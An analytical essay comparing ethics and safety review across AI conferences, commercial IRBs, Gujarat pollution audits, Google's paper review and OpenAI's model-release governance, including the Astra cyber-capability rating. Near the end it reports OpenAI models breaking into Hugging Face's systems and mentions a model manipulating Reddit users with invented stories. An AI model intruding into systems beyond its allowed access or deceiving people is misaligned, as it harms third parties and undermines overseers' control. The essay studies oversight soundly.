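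Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, giving the type of concern and explaining whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. No one would have to follow the earlier verdict, but the new conference could ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, without telling the technical reviewers where the paper had previously been submitted.

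This would remove most of the advantage of waiting for a new panel, but it has several problems:

- **Honesty.** A conference could check authors' answers against ICLR's public reviews but not against private ones. Even with public reviews, the researchers had to compare 601 pairs of papers by hand.
- **Workload.** ICLR alone would produce about 800 rejected papers with flags a year at the 2026 rate. NeurIPS flagged 502 papers in total in 2023.
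- **Suggestion.** An ethics reviewer who knows what worried someone else is more likely to worry about it too. Agreement would rise even if the original concern was wrong.
- **Abuse.** A flag that stays with a paper would be more useful to a reviewer who wants to slow down a rival.

Disclosing only concerns that an ethics reviewer has confirmed would help with the last three. However, conferences often don't conduct ethics reviews of papers they are about to reject. In 2023, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Many authors in the study may therefore have heard about the problem only from a technical reviewer, which makes it less surprising that they ignored it.

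The researchers also suggest a separate ethics submission early in a project, when authors can still change how they collect data. Stanford's panel shows that this is possible for a few dozen grant proposals, but a conference would need to review thousands of planned papers, including many that authors would never finish.

### How many flags hold up

Conferences differ in how often reviewers flag papers and how often the flagged concerns turn out to be real. All the conferences discussed here are large machine learning conferences except NAACL, which focuses on language processing.

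| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | over 9,000 | not given | 13 papers reviewed: 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,967 | 156 (7.9%) | 113 reviewed; ethics chairs wanted changes or rejection for 19 of the 30 still likely to get in |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 10,411 | 419 (4.0%) | no apparent issue in 103 of the 115 flagged without a category |
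| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 447 | 81 (18.1%) | 31 had confirmed issues |
| ICLR 2023 | not given | 190 | at least 20 discussed in detail; 5 accepted conditionally |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | not given |

The 2020 figures come from the conference chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The figures conflict with Liu and colleagues' claim that NeurIPS could not reject papers on ethical grounds alone until 2021. The chairs' account is probably more reliable because they ran the process, although technical reviewers also took part in those four decisions.

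These rates don't give a fair ranking of the conferences, because the conferences screened flags differently. In 2020, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. NAACL removed flags that appeared spurious before its ethics committee saw them, and its chairs made recommendations only on papers that were not already likely to be rejected. The clearest pattern is within NeurIPS 2022, where reviewers flagged dataset papers more than four times as often as other papers. A likely reason is that new datasets often contain information about real people.

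Even year-to-year changes in flag rates are hard to interpret, because the rules for flagging can change too. NeurIPS reported that its flag rate fell in 2023 and saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But that year it also began requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific area of concern. By the conference's own count, 80 of the 362 main-track flags in 2022 named no area. Excluding those, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

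That count of 362 also differs from the 419 that Luccioni and colleagues reported a year earlier. The count for the datasets track rose from 81 to 112. The increase equals the number of papers with confirmed issues, 31, so someone may have counted those papers twice.

Reviewers often give no reason for a flag. Luccioni and colleagues relayed a suggestion to make the comment box compulsory, but that may not be enough. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language processing conferences, requires a justification, yet *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that for most flagged papers, reviewers still leave the box empty or enter something like "N/A". ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), makes the explanation optional.

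The guidelines also list bad reasons for a flag. A paper does not need an ethics review just because it uses data or human annotators, deals with medicine or law, or lacks an ethics section. This should reduce false alarms. The guidelines define a substantial issue as one that poses an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition is more questionable, because a reviewer who follows it has little reason to flag a harmful practice that is already standard in the field.

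### Whether conference reviewers can afford to object

Conferences do fairly well on the first of the four tests of independence, because organizers appoint the ethics reviewers and authors have no say. Independence is less clear on payment, because authors do not pay reviewers but many people in the field draw a salary from an AI company. According to NeurIPS, two of its four ethics review chairs in 2022 worked at DeepMind and Hugging Face. Their employment is not evidence that they judged anything badly, and a conference without industry researchers would lose a lot of expertise.

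Conflict-of-interest rules address part of the problem. The rules in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook cover relatives, doctoral advisers and recent co-authors. In its 2020 instructions, NeurIPS also had reviewers keep their institutional domains up to date so that the system could avoid assigning them papers from their own institutions. These rules do not stop reviewers from being assigned a competitor's paper, or one whose methods their own employer also uses. A researcher at a company that trains on scraped images might hesitate to call scraping unethical, whoever wrote the paper.

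In 2021, NAACL added an unusual rule that no ethics reviewer could judge a paper from the country where they worked. The rule was meant to protect reviewers from repercussions for objecting to a paper, but it also excluded the people who know the local laws best.

Most conferences rely on anonymity to protect reviewers from retaliation, but anonymity can fail. After someone leaked reviewers' identities, NeurIPS threatened in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* to penalize anyone who retaliated, with penalties including bans from the conference. This may deter open harassment, but it can't do much about a senior researcher who quietly decides not to hire the person who flagged their paper.

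Authors largely control what reviewers see, because reviewers judge a paper and not the laboratory behind it. NeurIPS first required financial disclosures in 2020, but authors submitted them with the final version, after reviewers had finished (VentureBeat, 2020). ICLR does best on publication because it releases everything.

The people who review a paper's ethics usually don't have the power to block it. At NeurIPS 2022, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers, and the track chairs then made the decision. NAACL worked the same way. The ethics committee of the ACL, the association behind NAACL, has tried to keep this division of labor from becoming an excuse by advising reviewers and chairs that they should still feel free to reject a paper on ethical grounds themselves.

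### The LAION-5B dataset

Independent reviewers can still be wrong, and the NeurIPS 2022 paper on the LAION-5B dataset is a rare case where an ethics verdict can be compared with later evidence. LAION, a non-profit group, published the dataset, which contains 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The conference named the paper an outstanding paper, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) mentioned the dataset's scores for detecting toxic and sexual content.

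The LAION-5B paper also had an ethics review, which "found no serious ethical issues with LAION-5B", according to *DataComp* (2023). This account is second-hand and may leave out reservations that the reviewers expressed. *DataComp* cited the review to defend its own dataset, which was built in a similar way and had not been through a formal ethics review.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images and used classifiers to find further candidates. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed about a third of them. LAION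 withdrew the dataset and released a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, as The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports.

An ethics reviewer could not fairly have been expected to find these images by opening links. About one in two million links led to such an image, so a reviewer who opened 10,000 at random would have had a 0.5% chance of seeing one. But a reviewer could have asked whether the authors had checked their links against the existing lists of known abuse images, which Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends for future datasets. The risk was not obscure either, since 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images in their data. LAION (2023) responded that it had developed its own rigorous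 filters, but those filters had let the images through.

Other problems were much easier to find. In September 2022, two months before the award, an artist discovered private medical photographs of herself in the dataset. Journalists then found thousands of similar patient photographs, Biometric Update reported. Earlier that year, Google had decided not to release its Imagen image generator after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in a LAION dataset, according to Fortune (2023).

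The review's verdict therefore looks wrong about privacy, even given what people knew in 2022. One explanation is that scraping the web was normal, so a reviewer who looked only for harm outside the field's norms could have passed LAION-5B in good conscience. But those norms were already in dispute. In 2021, NAACL's ethics chairs had argued that it was time to stop scraping ever larger amounts of data, and they treated scraping a new dataset for distribution as more serious than reusing an old one.

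The case also shows that a written warning can have little effect. LAION advised against using the data in deployed systems without careful investigation, but companies trained commercial models on it, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes.

LAION-5B is famous because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often ethics reviewers make such mistakes. But a second panel that read only the paper could easily have missed the same images.

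### Language models as ethics screeners

A language model could apply the same instructions to every submission, whether or not a reviewer had flagged it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which GPT-4 checked authors' answers to the conference's 15-question checklist. Several questions concerned ethics, such as whether the authors had IRB approval and had described safeguards against misuse. Authors volunteered 234 papers before the deadline, and only they saw the results.

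More than 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterward found the tool useful. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these complaints may be out of date. The survey measured whether authors liked the advice, but nobody compared the model's answers on ethics with those of a panel of ethics reviewers.

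Such a comparison would have to separate two questions. The first is whether the model gives the same answer twice. The trial used a setting that makes GPT-4's output partly random, so the same paper could get different feedback on a second run. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype research ethics assistant, acknowledges this problem and notes that human reviewers vary too. Developers can reduce the model's variation by changing the setting or taking the majority answer from several runs.

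The second question is whether the screener's answers are right. A model that gave the same answers on every run would have a kappa of 1 with itself, even if it missed the same ten dangerous papers each time. In a simulation of general peer review, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models favored papers written by language models and gave lower scores to some human papers about limitations. If an ethics screener had the same bias, it would consistently penalize authors for being candid about risks. A test like Goldman and Katz's, with planted flaws and some sound papers mixed in, would measure accuracy better than a survey of authors.

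A screener that gave stable answers would still have one advantage over human panels. If several conferences used it, an author could no longer escape a flag just by submitting the same paper elsewhere, but might still escape it by rewriting the paper. Goldberg and colleagues had an AI rewrite the justifications on a checklist, inventing some of the content, and found that their checklist assistant became significantly more lenient even though the research was the same. Rewording was already the most common response among ICLR authors who responded to their flags at all.

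## Reviewers paid by those they review

A company that wants to test a medical device can pay a commercial IRB to review its protocol, whereas authors do not pay the people who review their conference papers. Because the company chooses and pays the board, a commercial board fails two of the four tests of independence. Federal officials still call these boards "independent" because they do not belong to the organization doing the research.

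### A fake trial sent to three boards

In 2008, investigators from GAO, the congressional watchdog, invented a device company and a trial to see whether they could get a commercial board to approve the trial. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

The device was a gel that would supposedly help women heal after surgery, and the protocol called for pouring a liter of it into the patient's abdomen. The investigators based the gel on a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew after deaths and infections, according to the hearing's chair in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). They forged a medical license for the lead researcher and left parts of the protocol vague. They then picked three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork.

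| Board | What it asked for | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | A consent form that a fifth grader could read | Approved, 7–0 | The device was "probably very safe", and the FDA had supposedly cleared it |
| Second board | Results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | Did not approve | Too little safety information; the gel might cause infection or sepsis |
| Third board | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of when and where the testing would happen | Rejected unanimously, according to a member | No evidence that the device was safe inside the body |

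The investigators withdrew the protocol from the second and third boards because they didn't have the expertise to answer the boards' questions. They learned the boards' reasons in later interviews, when members may have used stronger language in hindsight (one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board"). But the boards' written questions, sent before the interviews, already showed a more thorough review than Coast's.

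One doctor at Coast wondered whether the FDA had cleared the device, but he told the other members that the answer would not change his recommendation, and nobody checked. The chair voted for the study without reading the full protocol. Coast normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol, and it had sent out a coupon for a free review.

Coast complained that GAO had tricked it. BioWorld reports that Coast asked for proof that the lead researcher was licensed and that GAO responded with a forgery. The complaint is fair as far as the license goes, since none of the three boards questioned it. But the other two boards saw that the study was dangerous without detecting the fraud. Coast could also have caught the false claim about FDA clearance by searching a public database. When Congress asked for documents five months after the approval, Coast's staff needed only four or five hours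 to work out that the study was a sham.

In April 2009, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to allow no new subjects into the roughly 300 it already oversaw. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) describes this as a precaution, since the agency knew of no real Coast study that lacked adequate protection. FDA had sent Coast a warning letter about its review process a year earlier, according to The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB* (2009). Coast promised reforms, but The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors* (2009) reports that several large customers left, including the biotech firm Genentech. The company shut down within weeks.

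These three boards were inconsistent. Two picked at random would have agreed only a third of the time, even though the study should have been easy to judge.

The result is weaker evidence about the effect of payment. All three boards sold reviews to clients, so payment alone cannot explain why Coast approved the study and the others didn't. GAO didn't send the protocol to any university boards, which might have done better or worse. Three boards are also too few to show much about other commercial boards, especially since GAO chose ones with light paperwork. Even if it had chosen at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with anywhere from 1% to 91% of commercial boards approving the trial.

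However, a few lax boards can do a lot of damage if companies are free to look for them. GAO also tested this by setting up a fake board with a three-legged dog as its president and advertising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The research coordinator who had chosen the board cited its low price and quick turnaround. Genentech's reported departure from Coast suggests some companies avoid a board with a bad reputation, but only after somebody has exposed it.

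### The growth of commercial boards

Commercial boards have become much more important since Coast closed. In 2023, GAO reported that they make up only 2% of American boards but that the share of investigational drug research they review rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals, but the share had already reached 41% in 2020.

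Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the commercial boards' share of this work in 2021. That was about 44% of the total, slightly more than all university boards combined (42%). Both companies grew by buying or merging with smaller boards, and both have private equity owners. Advarra includes Chesapeake IRB, which took over Coast's ongoing work.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), one of the senators who requested the report, blamed private equity for worsening conflicts of interest, but GAO's evidence for this was weaker than the office's statement suggests. Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that pressure for profit or speed could distract boards from potential harm to research subjects. However, GAO did not check whether the boards' decisions changed after private equity bought them, or whether they differed from those of other boards.

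Defenders of commercial boards point first to their speed. In GAO's small sample, two commercial boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. A fast review can still be careful. Commercial boards often meet at least once a week and can pay their members and hire specialist staff, whereas most university board members are volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also spend time trying to improve a study's design. But Coast advertised its speed too, so a client can't tell from speed alone whether a board is efficient or careless.

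The other main defense is that commercial boards separate sales from review. Five of the six boards GAO interviewed barred people involved in business operations from serving on the board. Some also barred members from owning shares in the company, or kept investors from seeing protocols. These rules probably make it harder for a salesperson to push a study through. But a client who dislikes a board's decisions can still take its next study elsewhere, and the company's managers know this even if the board members never discuss it.

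Universities have a similar problem because they earn money from the research their boards review. Four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample didn't allow people responsible for attracting research funding to serve as members. Federal regulations don't require either kind of board to manage such organizational conflicts, and some experts told GAO there was no evidence that these practices led to more ethical decisions.

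Inspections do not settle whether paid boards are worse. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found its most serious level of violation in 7% of its inspections of commercial boards, compared with 4% of all its inspections. But the most common failings in the letters it sent to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which do not show whether a board's decisions were good.

Commercial boards were also inspected less than their share of the work would justify. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the other agency that inspects boards, did not complete its first routine inspection of a commercial board until 2022, and it found violations. A 2024 FDA assessment found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect them at least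 once every five years, according to GAO's later updates. In December 2025, OHRP reported that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

### Board members with ties to industry

A university board can also have members who take money from the companies whose studies they review. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of university boards about this in 2005 and again in 2014. GAO summarizes what members with conflicts of interest reported in the later survey:

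- 20% did not always disclose the conflict to the board.
- 32% did not always leave the room when the board considered the study.
- 25% voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

The Common Rule bars such members from voting. Disclosure had improved since 2005, when 45% admitted that they did not always disclose their ties. But the members were reporting on themselves, so the true figures could be higher. GAO's summary also does not show how they voted or whether their votes changed any decision.

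Most boards rely on members to declare their own conflicts. One board in GAO's sample also looks up its physicians in Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. This is a better safeguard because it can catch a member who doesn't declare a conflict.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this evidence shows what would happen if the party under review stopped choosing and paying the reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on that question, from a randomized experiment that tested such a change with factories in western India.

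Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

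The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one for two years, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
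4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these spot checks earned more.

The researchers also spot-checked some plants under the old system to compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the spot checks found that 59% did. Auditors had clustered their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would show compliance without being so low that they looked suspicious.

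| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Spot-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the spot checks found, so some of them were still understating pollution.

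About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of less water pollution. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system inflate the result, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

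### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the spot checks.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when they are paid from a pool. If nobody repeats the measurements, an assigned auditor can take a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even an honest auditor may skip the work. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment does not test it.

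The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just as the bonus started, but the start date was not randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The researchers could rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one.

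### What carries over to AI research

The most useful lesson for AI is that those 15 firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked. Qualifications and limits on repeat business had not been enough to prevent this. A developer that hires its own assessor creates much the same incentive as a plant that hired its own auditor, even if the assessor is well qualified.

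Paying AI auditors from a common fund, as some have proposed, would copy only one part of the Gujarat package. There is no reason in the experiment's results to expect that part to work alone, particularly if developers can still choose their auditors. The reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest reports on AI models might change little if nobody acts on the unfavorable ones.

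Spot checks are the hardest part to copy. A second technician can show that a particulate reading was wrong by measuring the same boiler ten days later, but when a second ethics panel disagrees with the first, as happened over opt-out consent in the WHEAT trial, the disagreement does not show which panel is right. Paying reviewers to match a second panel would reward them for guessing the majority view and withholding unusual objections.

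Someone else can check many of the facts behind an ethical judgment. They can search a dataset for known abuse images, ask a university whether its board approved a study, or repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions. Coast's worst mistake was about a checkable fact, whether the FDA had cleared the device. Spot checks can't settle whether a risk is worth taking, but they could make reviewers more careful about such facts.

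For the judgments themselves, the closest substitute is a planted case with a known answer, like GAO's fake trial. In 2023, GAO listed mock protocols as one possible way to measure how well boards protect people. The health department consulted experts on the options but adopted no new measure, and GAO still closed the recommendation. Planted cases work only when nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. They can test whether a board refuses to let someone pour a liter of untested gel into a patient, but they can't establish whether a parent's silence counts as consent, because people disagree about that.

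## Review inside companies: Google's papers and OpenAI's models

When an AI company reviews its own papers and models, the reviewers are its employees or directors, whereas commercial boards and pollution auditors are at least separate from the companies they review. Google's 2020 review of a research paper is the best-known case of internal review, partly because outside reviewers judged the same paper.

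### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Google's researchers need the company's approval before they publish. In October 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked for approval to publish a paper she had written with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

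The paper received three verdicts and one order:

1. Google's approval system cleared the paper within about a day, and the authors submitted it to the FAccT conference.
2. A second group at Google then reviewed it and decided that it did not meet the company's bar for publication.
3. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.
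4. FAccT's own reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, defended the second verdict in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had given one day's notice when the company required two weeks. He also thought the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru's complaint was mainly about secrecy. By her account, nobody would tell her who had reviewed the paper, and a manager could only read the objections aloud. She asked for the reviewers' names and their exact feedback, and wrote that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2, Google replied that it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately. Both sides agree that she set conditions, but Gebru says that she offered to discuss leaving, did not resign, and was fired.

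The argument about notice is weak. Gebru's colleagues checked the approval system's records and reported in an open letter that nearly half of all papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review.

Dean's scientific criticism is harder to dismiss, since a paper can cite a lot of work (the draft MIT Technology Review saw had 128 references) and still miss the relevant part. But a missing reference is usually fixed by adding it, and Bender told the magazine that she was open to doing so. Google seems to have held this paper to a rule it seldom enforced, and it had a commercial reason to dislike the conclusions, but this does not prove that it wanted to suppress criticism of its products.

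Google could order its employees to remove their names from the paper, but it had no power to stop a professor in Seattle from publishing it. The paper came out with four of its seven authors named, including Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". If Google had employed all seven, the second verdict would probably have been final and FAccT's reviewers would never have given theirs.

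### Sensitive topics

In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, location data and content recommendation systems, which are central to YouTube. Reuters based its account on internal documents and interviews with staff.

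In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they later removed every reference to Google's products from their paper.

A company has good reasons to check papers for trade secrets, private data and legal problems. A lawyer can remove a customer's name without affecting a paper's findings, but a manager who changes the tone can alter what readers conclude from those findings, and readers can't tell that this happened. Conference reviewers can't correct for it because they see only the version the company approved.

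Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. That month it also promised new procedures for handling sensitive departures and a simpler process for approving papers. Reuters reported that managers planned to make approval more transparent by mid-year, and that some teams were already trying out a questionnaire to help researchers assess a project's risks. These changes could help researchers learn of objections before they submitted a paper, but Google still chose the reviewers and decided what to publish.

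Publication review at AI companies later became stricter, mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might have looked like retaliation. The second decision is harder to explain as simple self-protection, but both kept safety findings from the public.

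OpenAI has faced similar complaints. WIRED reported in December 2025 that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after warning colleagues that the company's economic research team was coming under pressure to advocate for OpenAI. The company disputed this. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. These accounts come from people who left on bad terms or spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the companies can count the papers that were never published.

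### How a model gets released at OpenAI

Blocking a paper keeps information from the public, but wrongly approving a model can harm people directly. OpenAI has published documents that together describe four steps in deciding on a release.

Before release, staff test a model for signs that it has reached a new level of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, sets out three tiers of danger in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control. The most dangerous tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

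Some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so staff also consider evidence such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. They then make a "holistic judgment", in the framework's words. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. This policy is cautious, but two careful groups applying it could easily interpret the same results differently.

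The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI (2023) set up the group in the first version of its rules on catastrophic risk, under which a separate Preparedness team would test models and report regularly to the group. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up that team. The company denied this and told TNW that research leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

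OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the current version of its 2023 rules, allows the company's leadership to approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. The group therefore has about as much formal power as an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release. This is the only step at which anyone outside the company's management can withhold approval.

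These steps don't cover every risk equally. In 2023, OpenAI planned to grade models on persuasion from "low" to "critical", like the other risks. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI has no finished tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release often deals with it better than testing beforehand. A model that could win arguments on Reddit by inventing life stories might therefore go through all four steps without crossing any threshold for manipulation.

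### A committee of directors

OpenAI made the committee a separate oversight body in September 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named three other members: Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee by then.

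All four were also directors of OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Nearly everyone on that board also sits on the company's board. Kolter was the one exception, and he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

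The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers part of their agreements with OpenAI about its new structure. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, notes that the committee is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers.

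For a long time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company took certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody at the company had pushed back.

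These delays are evidence that the committee can stop a model, at least for a while. Nobody at the University of Zurich could have delayed the Reddit experiment in this way. But Kolter did not reveal which models the committee delayed or why, and OpenAI might have pushed back much harder if the committee had wanted to stop a model permanently.

### The Astra model

Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, was a harder test for the committee. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already had a serious security failure, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its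 largest planned training run on hold.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, and Astra became its first model at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2023 definition required a model to do this across *all* software projects. The newer definition is more cautious because a model reaches the top level sooner.

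According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had intended to update its framework before any model became Critical, because the existing version did not set out safeguards for such a model. OpenAI gave Astra that rating without making the update, so it was working out the safeguards while preparing the release. The critics also report that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on August 28.

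OpenAI has since released Astra, so the committee evidently allowed the release. That may have been the right decision. The company had added monitoring and isolated its training systems, and the committee may have insisted on further precautions in private. But a committee with no finished standard must rely heavily on its own judgment, and the argument for that judgment comes mostly from the people who built the model. English ethics committees disagreed about opt-out consent when existing guidance similarly did not settle the question.

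In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the committee and to the Foundation's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He later founded a nonprofit research center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says he will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

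The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement about a month before the deadline. He is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His past job at OpenAI ties him to the company but also makes him harder to mislead about how a model was trained. Two members who are not on the company's board are better than one, though they may still be a minority of the committee.

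### Safety cases and the rules of November 2026

A committee that reviews only releases can act too late. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Conference ethics review can also come too late.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, tries to fix this by adding a review before staff can use a research model in their ordinary work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new rules, describes three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next.

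| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The model's own training, filters and investigation of misuse |

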